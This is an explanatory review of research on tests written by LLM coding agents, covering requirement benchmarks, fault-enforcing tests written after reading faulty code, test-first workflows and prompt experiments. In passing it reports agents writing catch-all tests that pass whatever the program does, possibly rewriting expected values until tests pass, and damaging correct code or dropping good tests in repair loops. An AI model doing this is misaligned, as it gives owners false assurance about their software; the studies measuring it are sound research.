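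Better configurations also gain mostly by getting more tests to run. With DeepSeek, OpenHands had no reasoning and passed far fewer tests overall than Codex. But on the requirements where both passed, 54.4% of OpenHands's tests were kill-complete, compared with 51.5% of Codex's.

The result for any one requirement depends partly on chance. When Qi and colleagues repeated the work with five configurations, up to 17% of the kill-complete verdicts changed. Taking the best of three attempts raised the share of kill-complete tests by 8.6 to 10.2 points (from 36.2% to 44.8% for Codex with DeepSeek, on the sample they repeated). But they chose the best attempt by running each one on the mutants and comparing it with the developers' test. Someone with a new program has no such test and would need another way to identify the best attempt.

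### What the generated tests leave out

Aider and OpenHands failed mostly because they delivered no test. Aider's model often repeated itself until it reached its output limit, and OpenHands used up its 200 model calls exploring the project. Codex's most common problem was writing tests that used things that don't exist or connected existing ones wrongly. Forty of Luna's tests for PrestaShop called `Tools::link_rewrite()`, a function the project doesn't have.

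Qi and colleagues used fixed rules, a model as judge and manual checks to examine 200 agent-written tests that passed but weren't kill-complete. For each configuration, at least 90% of these tests fell short where the requirement left something unstated.

Over half the time, the unstated part was the setup. One python-docx scenario concerns "latent styles", settings for the styles built into Word. The developers' test opens a prepared Word file that contains such a style. The test by Codex with GPT-6 Sol built the style in code instead of opening the file. It passed, but killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test kills. Across the python-docx scenarios where the developers' test opens a prepared file, 81.8% of the generated tests that also opened one were kill-complete, compared with 24.6% of those that built the starting state themselves.

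In up to 28% of the cases, the requirement left out part of the expected outcome. In 25 Algorand scenarios, the requirements name a few fields in a response from the blockchain, but the developers' test compares the entire response. An agent can therefore meet the requirement by checking only the named fields. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these scenarios were kill-complete, and Claude Code with Sonnet wrote all 9.

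A smaller group of tests contained fallbacks or caught every possible error, so a step passed whatever the program did. This accounted for 10% of the cases for Codex with DeepSeek, and it is hard to attribute to the requirement.

Qi and colleagues call the main problem an "information gap", but in 120 of the 200 cases the missing information was in project files the agent could have read. In most of the other 80, it existed only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed.

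A programmer extending an existing project would normally have those tests. *Generating Project-Specific Test Cases with Requirement Validation Intention* (2025) describes IntentionTest, a system that finds a similar test in the project and has a model edit it to fit the new requirement. An agent that builds a program from nothing has no earlier tests to edit, so the benchmark's restriction is realistic in that case.

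### Whether the standard is too strict

A test can satisfy the text of a requirement and still differ from the developers' test. For example, the latent-styles scenario doesn't require the style to come from a file, and the Algorand sentences don't cover the rest of the response. Long scenarios are also harder because a test that misses even one kill out of 121 isn't kill-complete. Among the high-reasoning configurations, the share of kill-complete tests fell from 45.8% for the shortest third of scenarios to 22.7% for the longest third.

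Qi and colleagues respond partly by loosening the standard. If a test needs to reproduce only 95% of the developers' kills, Codex with DeepSeek succeeds on 53.9% of requirements instead of 33.8%. Near misses therefore account for about 20 points of the 49-point gap between passing and kill-complete tests, leaving 29 points.

On average, a passing test by Codex with DeepSeek reproduces 91% of the kills. Many of those kills don't require checking the result, because the mutant crashes the program or stops a later step from running, and any test that goes through the same actions will kill it. Qi and colleagues emptied the Then steps of the developers' tests and found that only about 34 of the 121 kills per test depended on them. A test that performed the developers' actions and checked nothing at the end would therefore reproduce about 70% of the kills. About a third of the passing tests fall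 short of the 95% standard, and these must miss roughly a fifth to a quarter of the kills on average.

When Qi and colleagues counted only the kills that depend on the Then steps, the gap narrowed by 24% to 37%. They also found that 78% of the tests by Codex with DeepSeek that weren't kill-complete had run the faulty code for at least one fault they missed and still passed, so taking a different route through the program doesn't fully explain why these tests missed faults.

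Another of their checks gives more support to the objection. When they counted only mutants inside the code that carries out the required behaviour, the gap for Codex with DeepSeek was 11.9 points instead of 49. They present this as a sign that the gap persists, which it does, but most of it has gone. Much of what the generated tests miss must lie in surrounding code, such as the code that loads a file before the behaviour begins. (A model drafted the map of which code belongs to which behaviour, so the boundary is approximate.)

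The share of kill-complete tests is therefore best read as a low estimate of how many tests are adequate, and the pass rate as a high one. The share of tests that check the stated behaviour is probably well above 34%. But most program owners rely on a test to catch faults at any step along the way, and for that purpose the lower figure is more accurate.

### Stating more in the requirement

If unstated details cause weak tests, stating them should help. One of the researchers rewrote some requirements in ordinary language, adding what the developers' tests set up or check. For 17 of the Algorand scenarios, the additions included a statement that the whole response must match. The number of kill-complete tests Luna wrote rose from 2 to 14 on those 17, and from 25 to 36 on 60 python-docx scenarios with an unclear setup. Because the additions came from the developers' tests, the experiment shows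 that agents can use such details, but not that a customer would think to write them down.

A general instruction that requires no knowledge of the answer also helped. Qi and colleagues told agents to set up each scenario with the project's own test data and helpers. On 231 requirements from the same two projects, this raised the share of kill-complete tests by 6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 8 for Sol and 15 for Luna.

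In *RESTestBench*, Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of detail more systematically. They wrote a vague and a precise version of each of 106 requirements for three web services. They also made 228 mutants by hand, each of which breaks a particular requirement. One mutant returns the list of users with their email addresses swapped, so a test that checks only that the addresses are present will miss it. Ten models wrote one test per requirement without running the service.

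Claude Sonnet 4.5 killed 92% of the mutants with the precise requirements. With the vague ones, the strongest models killed between 49% and 54%, and scores were typically 26 to 40 points lower. The precise versions list the operations to perform and the values to verify, so much of the test design is already done. Even so, only the text changes between the two conditions, while the model and the program stay the same, so the comparison is the best evidence here that missing details weaken tests.

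Missing details can also cause false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote tests that required a service to reject bad requests with error code 422, a common convention, but the service uses 400.

Two other studies are less conclusive. *Sakura* (Stennett, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described 488 developer-written tests at three levels of detail and had agents recreate them. Google's Gemini CLI wrote tests that targeted over 60% of the functions in the developers' tests when given the most detailed descriptions, but only 18% to 23% when given the least detailed. The study used models from 2025 and compared the tests' structure and coverage without using mutants.

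Ma and Eisty, by contrast, found no clear link between a requirement's ambiguity and how accurately five models predicted the results. All five predicted every result correctly for one requirement rated 4 out of 5 for ambiguity, and several struggled with another rated 1. Ten requirements, rated by a chatbot, are too few to outweigh the larger experiments. But the requirements came from a well-known Java library, and Ma and Eisty suggest that a model's training may matter more than the wording. A model that already knows how a library behaves can fill gaps in its description, but it can't do that for a shop's private rules.

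### Weak tests from detailed specifications

More detailed requirements don't solve the whole problem. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long specifications of 165 command-line programs, typically over 5,000 words each, and asked for a complete set of tests. Each mutant breaks one requirement stated in the specification, so if an agent's tests miss it, the cause isn't an unstated requirement.

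Claude Opus 5 wrote the best tests. About 96% of them passed on the correct program, but together they killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests killed 50.1%, and those of four other models killed less than 40%. The models were much better at building the programs than at testing them. From the same specifications, Opus and Astra wrote programs that passed about 92% of the reference tests.

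Unclear wording in the requirements doesn't explain these scores. When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program, so it could try out anything unclear, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%. The share of mutants the tests killed barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%.

The missed faults often appeared only with a combination of inputs that no test tried. One program searches code for patterns, and its specification says that it can search several files. One mutant ignores the second file, but Sol's test supplied only one, so the mutant passed. In another case, a test tried the right input but checked too little. Opus's test asked the same program for a script for a command shell called Elvish, then checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. A mutant that returned a script for a different shell passed.

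These scores aren't comparable with those of Req2Test-Bench, where the scenario already specifies which case to test. Here the agent also has to decide which of several hundred behaviours are worth testing. The mutants are also unusually hard to detect, because Egashira and colleagues chose ones that few reference tests reveal. Nearly three-quarters of them fail exactly one reference test, whereas an ordinary bug would probably fail more.

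When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of mutants killed by Sol's tests fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Agents seem to need a detailed document to write strong tests, and still leave out many of the tests it calls for.

Agents that can read the code do better by the usual measures. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, had three agents write tests for 240 existing projects, and on average the agents' tests killed more mutants than the developers' tests. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests, with Claude Code writing over seven times as many as the developers. When Pasternak and colleagues replaced every function in each program with a stub that does nothing, some tests still passed, most often Claude Code's. Like the empty step definition,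 such a test adds to the count of passing tests without checking the function it calls.

### Assertions in everyday projects

Tests that check little or nothing also turn up outside experiments. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files that coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists.

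That figure overstates the problem, partly because a change to an existing file may add a few lines to a test that already has good assertions. Banik and colleagues also count every plain true-or-false check as weak, even one like `assert ships_free(60)`, which tests the shop's rule well.

Newly created files can be judged more fairly because the whole test is visible. The share of these files with at least one strong kind of assertion ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better. Even the assertions counted as strong only compare a result with an expected value, and the search couldn't check whether that value was right.

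## Tests that copy the faults of the code they check

A wrong expected value can come from the code itself. Suppose an agent has written the shop's shipping rule with a small fault:

```
def shipping_cost(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The rule was "over 50 euros", so an order of exactly 50 euros should pay for shipping. A language model then reads this function in order to test it. It works out that the function returns 0 at 50 euros and takes that as the expected result:

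```
def test_order_of_fifty():
    assert shipping_cost(50) == 0
```

The model has chosen the best possible input but the wrong expected result, so the test passes and misses the fault. Months later the owner notices the lost shipping fees, a programmer changes `>=` to `>`, and the test fails even though the program is now correct. The programmer has to work out whether the correction broke something or the test was already wrong. An agent in a repair loop might undo the correction.

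Older test generators such as EvoSuite, which don't use language models, run the program and copy its outputs into assertions. These assertions serve as *regression tests*, which reveal when a later change alters something that used to work. This method goes wrong only when the code is already faulty, because the test then records a wrong output as the expected value.

### Faulty changes to three Python projects

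*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often generated tests record a fault as correct behaviour. The researchers took 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review, from the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). The maintainers had already merged these changes, so the researchers treated the merged code as correct. They then made 60,780 mutants of the functions near the changes.

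The researchers kept a mutant only if it passed the project's own tests, because maintainers would probably have noticed a fault that failed them. A language model also had to write a test that distinguished the mutant from the correct code within eight attempts. This requirement removed mutants that behave the same as the original.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then wrote a test for each remaining faulty version. It received the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two, but never the correct version. The test had to run the changed lines and pass on the faulty code. If it didn't, the model could revise it, with up to six turns in total. Tools that generate regression tests commonly apply this rule and discard tests that still fail at the end. Charoosaei and colleagues also kept those tests, to see what such tools discard.

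They ran all 16,416 tests on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fail | pass | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Fault-enforcing | pass | fail | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Weak | pass | pass | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Invalid | fail | fail | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

A fault-enforcing test, like the 50-euro test in the shop, treats the code's faulty behaviour as correct. Each project had between 3.5 and 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. Most of the other tests were weak: they ran the changed code but gave the same result on both versions.

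The table makes the usual practice look better than it is. An ordinary tool would discard every test that fails on the code being tested, which removes the invalid tests but also all the fault-revealing ones. Of the remaining tests, about 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas are fault-enforcing, and the rest are weak.

One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, the routine that searches for a best value, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. A person would probably find that odd, but the model treated the error as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Even without these tests, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 2.6 to 1.

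Charoosaei and colleagues ran the fault-enforcing tests on the old code, which the model had also seen. They were checking whether the model had written these tests because it expected the old behaviour, which a mutation had happened to restore. This explained only 0.2% of the cases they could compare.

It's less clear how much of the result comes from the model trusting the code and how much from the rule that tests must pass. Under that rule, a model might write a correct test, see it fail on the faulty code, and change the expected value so the test passes. Charoosaei and colleagues name both causes and leave separating them to future work.

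The percentages also apply only to code known to be faulty. If one change in ten had a fault of this kind, fault-enforcing tests would make up roughly 1% to 2% of all generated tests. The faults were artificial, and the share of fault-enforcing tests varied a lot between pull requests, with 53 of the 145 producing none. Charoosaei and colleagues tried only Haiku. A larger model might detect more of the faults, though they suggest that it might also follow the instruction to produce a passing test more faithfully.

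### What happens to these tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues tested whether ordinary development gets rid of such tests by following 2,480 of them through the later pull requests in their sample, up to 49 per test. At each step they put the same fault into the newer version of the project, then ran the test with and without the fault.

At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect their fault, all in pandas and all because of unrelated changes nearby.

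This is not very surprising, because the fault and the test stayed the same and would normally keep matching unless the code around them changed. The experiment also couldn't include anyone noticing the fault and correcting the test, because the real projects never had the fault. It does show that these tests don't stop matching the fault on their own.

Tests that the projects' developers added over the following months exposed the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. In those cases, neither the faulty nor the corrected program can pass both the developers' test and the generated one, so somebody has to decide which test is wrong.

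In what they describe as a deliberately harsh stress test, Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated a project that merges one faulty change after another, each with a test that enforces its fault. With up to 24 faults in the code at once, the other faults stopped a test from agreeing with its own fault in at most 0.37% of runs. The projects' own tests caught between 14% and 30% of the accumulated faults individually.

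### When the code comes before the tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, removed the rule that tests must pass. Their models could revise a test only if it didn't compile, so they never had to change an expected value to match the code. Any harm from faulty code would therefore come from reading it, rather than from revising tests until they passed.

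The tasks were short Python exercises from three public collections, each with a written description and reference tests. Models wrote ten solutions to each exercise. The researchers discarded correct solutions and any that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. For each exercise, they then chose the remaining program that failed the fewest tests, so its faults were fairly subtle.

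Five models then wrote tests under several conditions. In some, the model received only the description, only the code, or both. Another condition imitated a common way of working with a coding agent. The conversation contained a request for a program, the faulty program as the model's answer, and then a request for tests. The researchers compared this with a fresh conversation that contained only the description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

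Tests from the fresh conversation detected about 25% of the faults on average, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with working from the description alone.

| Model | Loss when the code is added to the description | Loss when the code comes earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
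| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarize the code first or check its own answers didn't recover the loss in fault detection either.

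A test *triggers* a fault when it runs an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different results, whatever the test expects. Tests written from the description detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest, which is the best evidence about the cause. So the tests written with the code in view were often reaching the faulty behaviour but expecting the wrong result, as in the 50-euro test. Differences in the number of tests or the lines they ran didn't explain the gap.

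The title mentions coding before testing, but the experiment changed more than the order, because the fresh conversation also had no code in it. The important factor seems to be whether the model can see the code when it chooses the expected result. An agent that writes its tests second, in a separate conversation without the code, should be as well protected as one that writes them first.

For one of the three collections, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the descriptions with versions that were deliberately incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Tests written from these alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions together with the code.

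### Older studies, and one that points the other way

Two studies from 2024 found much the same with older models. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, short programming tasks. When the models saw only the task description, about 72% of their tests were correct. Adding correct code raised this slightly, to 73.9%, while adding faulty code lowered it to 47.1%.

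Of 41 real bugs from open-source Python projects, tests written from the corrected code detected 13.5%, and tests written from the faulty code detected 7.1%. These were the easier cases, picked from nearly a thousand because the models had written at least some correct tests for them.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested how four models judge finished assertions from 24 Java projects. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when given the correct class (a unit of code that groups related functions), but only 47% of the same assertions when the class contained a fault.

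They also found that the models rely on names to work out what a program is for. The test name `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, for example, nearly gives the expected result. When the researchers replaced such names with `test0` and `var1` in a second set of tests, written by developers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. This may be one reason why a model is sometimes not misled by a fault. If the code does one thing and its names suggest another, the model has some evidence of what the programmer meant.

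Papadakis worked on three of these four studies, so those three are not fully independent of one another. The study by Huang and colleagues comes from a different group, and its findings agree with theirs.

A smaller experiment seems to contradict them. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that reveals it, and removed the assertions from the tests. Two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, wrote new ones. When the models were given only the rest of the test, 40.7% of their attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. When they were also given the whole faulty class, 53.6% did.

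Most of that gain came from writing Java that compiles. The share of attempts that compiled rose from 49.4% to 76.3% when models could see the class. Among the attempts that compiled, about 83% were right without the class and about 70% with it, but this comparison is rough because the attempts that compiled weren't the same ones in each condition. Models need some information about the code to write a test that runs, but names, inputs and outputs may be enough.

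### Wrong answers without any faulty code

Models also write wrong expected values when there is no code to copy. In *NEXUS*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, write complete tests from descriptions alone, then checked by hand whether each wrong test had an invalid input or a wrong expected output. On six of the seven benchmarks, the expected output was at fault in 80% to 91% of the wrong tests. On the seventh, they found no invalid inputs.

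That fits the oracle problem, but the model also had to do the calculations without running any code. A small model can interpret a sorting rule correctly and still put two numbers in the wrong order. The figures don't show how many wrong tests a larger model would write, or whether its mistakes would divide the same way.

To fix this, Huang, Du and their co-workers built a system, also called Nexus, that deliberately brings code back in. Four copies of a model first discuss the expected outputs, focusing on different things, such as the wording of the description or unusual inputs. The model then writes its own version of the program and runs the tests on it. If a test fails, the model reads the error and may correct the test.

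On the TestEval benchmark, discussion alone brought GPT-4.1-mini's share of correct tests to 59.1%, and one round of running and correcting raised it to 78.7%. The method helps because the model's program is evidently right more often than the answers the model works out without running code. But the model wrote this program itself, so a fault in it could end up in the tests, as in the shop. Where the program has a fault, the procedure tends to change a correct test to match it.

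### Writing the tests first

An agent can avoid copying faults from the code into its tests by writing the tests before the code exists, as ARC does, or by having them written without access to the code. Such tests can catch mistakes in the program when the model understood the requirement while writing the test. For example, if an agent knows that "over 50" excludes 50 but types `>=` by accident, a test written from the requirement can catch the error. It can also catch a misreading that happens only while coding.

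The table applies this to the shop.

| What went wrong | Test written while reading the code | Test written from the requirement alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent typed `>=` by accident, or misread the rule only while coding | May copy the fault | Fails, if it tries 50 euros |
| The agent read "over 50" as "50 or more" both times | Passes | Passes |
| The code is wrong at 50 euros, but no test tries 50 | Passes | Passes |
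| The requirement doesn't mention discounts | Probably follows the code | Depends on the model's guess |

Only the first row clearly improves. The third depends on which inputs the tests use. In Req2Test-Bench, agents that wrote tests without seeing the code still missed many faults.

Keeping the tests independent of the code is also harder once a repair loop begins. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model writes tests for a missing function, then writes the function, and may revise both for up to ten rounds. From the second round on, the model has already seen its own code when it revises the tests. It has to be able to revise them because some are wrong. On 455 functions from eight Python projects, GPT-5-mini's solutions passed all the project's tests 68.4% of the time when it wrote the function directly, and 78.2% of the time with this method. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share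 rose from 73.6% to 90.8%.

Writing the tests first seems to account for little of this gain. In a separate experiment on programming puzzles, where the models never ran their tests, telling them to write tests first added between 0.6 and 1.7 points. Running the tests and revising everything helped far more.

Most of the functions that still failed had passed the agent's own tests. Yu and colleagues think the agent didn't fully understand the task, so its code and tests agreed with each other and were wrong in the same places. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent damaged correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a good test to suit wrong code.

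### When the model misreads the requirement twice

The problem in the second row of the table is the hardest to fix. If the model misreads the phrase the same way every time, the test will repeat the code's mistake, regardless of which is written first or what the model can see.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models repeat their mistakes in this way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a manual analysis of about 650 partly correct programs. Many that seemed to fail in different ways had the same underlying fault, and particular models kept producing the same faulty reasoning. On one problem, many programs used a slow method where a short formula would do, so they failed the same tests with large inputs. But the study compared programs with other programs, and a model may not make the same mistake when it writes a test.

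In the coding-before-testing experiment, the tests written from the description alone still missed about three-quarters of the faults. The researchers picked faults that few reference tests reveal, which must explain some of the misses. Others may come from shared misreadings of the description, but the results don't separate the two causes.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) is the most direct attempt to observe a misreading shared by a program and its tests, but it didn't find one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from precise specifications, five times each, and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs passed hidden reference tests, so there was no misreading for the tests to share. Sion and April then ran the tests on 46 faulty versions of the services. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. The same model in a fresh conversation, writing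 tests from the specification and adding more after reading the code, detected 95.4%.

The difference came from behavior the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, the payment service had to recognize a repeated payment even if the user had logged out and back in. Every program did this, but none of the builder's tests checked for it.

Tests that the model wrote in a fresh conversation with the code in view did slightly better than those it wrote from the specification alone (93.7% against 90.6%). The code here was correct, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier studies. Showing the model faulty code still does harm, and the person asking for tests usually doesn't know whether the code is correct.

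Having a different company's model write the tests might catch more faults, because that model might misread different things. In this experiment, GPT-5.5's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. But the builder hadn't misread anything here, so there was no misreading for a second model to correct. GPT-5.5 may also have written weaker tests, so a single pair of models can't settle whether switching models helps.

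Code and tests probably share misreadings less often when the specification is precise and the model is strong. Customers' documents are seldom that precise, and when a model misunderstands one, the customer has to explain what they meant.

Writing tests without seeing the code can at least reveal questions that the specification leaves open. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, such as whether uppercase and lowercase letters count as the same in non-English alphabets. Sonnet raised that question in four of five runs when it wrote tests from the specification alone. It never did so when it had built the program itself or saw the finished code from the start, perhaps because the code already treated the letters one way or the other. Neither model asked in any run whether an administrator may read other people's documents.

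## An experiment on asking coding agents for more or fewer tests

Most of the experiments so far judged generated tests by the faults they catch, but agents also write tests to guide their own work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs of coding agents and found little sign that such tests helped. However, their agents were repairing existing projects, while ARC and TDDev, which gained a great deal from tests, build new programs.

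### Six models and 500 repair tasks

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent receives the report and a copy of the project and has to change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if the changed code passes the benchmark's reference tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that features that worked before still work.

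Chen and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases, but the model decides whether and when to write tests. The table gives the results for six models from late 2025.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
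| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

Of the 500 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but wrote a test file for only 12 (2.4%). Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 63.4% and wrote a test file for 97.6%.

GPT-5.2 and Kimi differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show that tests are useless. GPT-5.2 may be better at working out a fix by reading the code, and Kimi might have solved even fewer tasks without its tests. Comparing tasks within one model doesn't show whether tests help either. Five of the six models wrote test files slightly more often on tasks they solved, but agents ran their test files more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times on average, against 4.8). The extra runs probably mean that harder problems take more attempts, not that testing causes failure.

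The count also misses a lot of testing because it covers only new Python files with names like `test_shipping.py`. It excludes short checks that the model types at the command line and runs of the project's existing tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 public runs of GPT-5.2 with the same agent and found an average of two test commands per run. Since the model hardly ever wrote test files, most of those commands probably ran existing tests.

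### Printing values instead of checking them

The other five models used their test files largely to inspect values. The files contain 44,196 statements that print values the program computed, but only 8,796 assertions. Each model averaged more of these print statements than assertions, on both solved and unsolved tasks.

In the shop, such a statement might be:

```
print(shipping_cost(50))
```

This line displays 0 or 5 and can't fail unless the function crashes. The model uses the number to choose its next step. Programmers also do this when they don't yet know what a piece of code does, because a print statement, unlike an assertion, doesn't need an expected answer. Between 70% and 78% of the prints showed a concrete value, such as a returned result or a field of an object. Most of the rest reported errors or whether an operation had succeeded.

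Printing is therefore a way to inspect a program, and it can help an agent understand a bug before it can work out the right answer. But the model still has to judge whether the printed value is right, and it may accept a wrong one, as models do when they read faulty code before writing a test. A file of prints also gives the program's owner poor evidence that the program works, because it runs without an error both on the shop that charges shipping on a 50-euro order and on the mutant that doesn't.

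Agents also print values in scripts that they never save. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,200 runs with newer models and identified scripts that repeated an earlier one with small changes. Of the repeated scripts that agents typed directly into the command line, 81% to 93% inspected values without asserting anything. Claude Code has a built-in instruction not to create files unless absolutely necessary, so it types most of its repeated scripts into the command line, and a count of test files would miss them.

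### Changing the prompt

Chen and colleagues ran four of the models again on the same 500 tasks with changed prompts, to compare each model with itself. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to create at least one new test file that runs. They told Kimi and DeepSeek not to create any new test files or scripts, and removed the advice about edge cases from their prompt.

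The models mostly complied. Asked for more tests, GPT-5.2 went from writing no test file to writing at least one on 93% of the tasks. Gemini did so on 37%, and it had already written test files on most of the others. Asked for fewer, Kimi stopped writing test files on 68% of the tasks and DeepSeek on 75%, although Kimi still wrote some on 30%.

| Model | Request | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Difference in points (95% interval) | Input tokens |
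|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | more tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | 0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | more tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

The totals changed by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

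The savings are much clearer. Kimi used about half as many input tokens and made 35% fewer calls to the model. It used about 0.56 million input tokens per solved task, instead of 1.05 million. Someone paying for thousands of routine fixes might accept losing a few of them to save that much, but the savings probably wouldn't justify the lost fixes in a payment system.

### The 27 gains and 27 losses

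GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with each prompt. When it had to write tests, it solved 27 tasks that it had failed with the other prompt and failed 27 that it had solved. Perhaps the tests mattered a great deal, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. A new test might reveal a case the agent forgot, or a wrong expected value might lead it to damage a correct fix. If so, an agent that wrote tests only where they helped could solve more than 359.

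Chance may explain most of it, though. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, and agents often get different results even when nothing has changed. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an earlier agent for the same kind of work, reports six runs of the same setup on 300 tasks. A single run solved 17.9% of the tasks on average, and two runs together solved 23.9%, so two runs disagreed on about 12% of the tasks, or 2 × (23.9 − 17.9). GPT-5.2's results changed between prompts on 54 of 500 tasks, or 11%. The comparison is rough because the model and the tasks were different.

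Across the four models, 16% of results changed on tasks where the model started or stopped writing test files as requested, and 13% changed on tasks where it didn't. The tests may have had some effect, but most of the gains and losses would probably have occurred without the change in test writing.

### What the intervals leave open

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The 95% intervals give the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Kimi's interval is −6.4 to +1.2 points, so leaving out new tests might lead it to solve as many as 32 fewer tasks out of 500, or as many as six more. GPT-5.2's interval is narrower but still includes a difference of 14 tasks in either direction.

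To show that two methods are equally effective, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Lin and colleagues chose 5 points for a related experiment, and only one of their six comparisons met the standard. In the table, the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini would fall within a 5-point limit, but those for Kimi and DeepSeek would not. The two models that wrote fewer tests also both solved fewer tasks. Together they lost 113 tasks and gained 91. This could easily be chance, but a small benefit from tests would produce a similar result.

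More runs would make small differences easier to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points typically takes about nine runs of each version. Chen and colleagues had one run of each version, and they took the runs with the original prompt from a public leaderboard. Some of those used an older version of mini-SWE-agent, which could also cause small differences.

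### Why tests helped more in new programs

Kong and colleagues found that removing the generated tests lowered ARC's score by 11 to 47 points. TDDev's researchers first reported gains of 34 to 48 points; the gains in the conference version of their study are smaller but still large. For this version, Wan and colleagues built 20 applications, let the plain agent read the tests too, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score every finished program. When Sonnet also wrote the code, TDDev raised the score by 15.5 to 23.7 points.

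Tests probably help most when a program still has many faults and the tests give the agent accurate information it couldn't otherwise get. This is a judgement from comparing quite different studies, none of which varied the possible causes one at a time.

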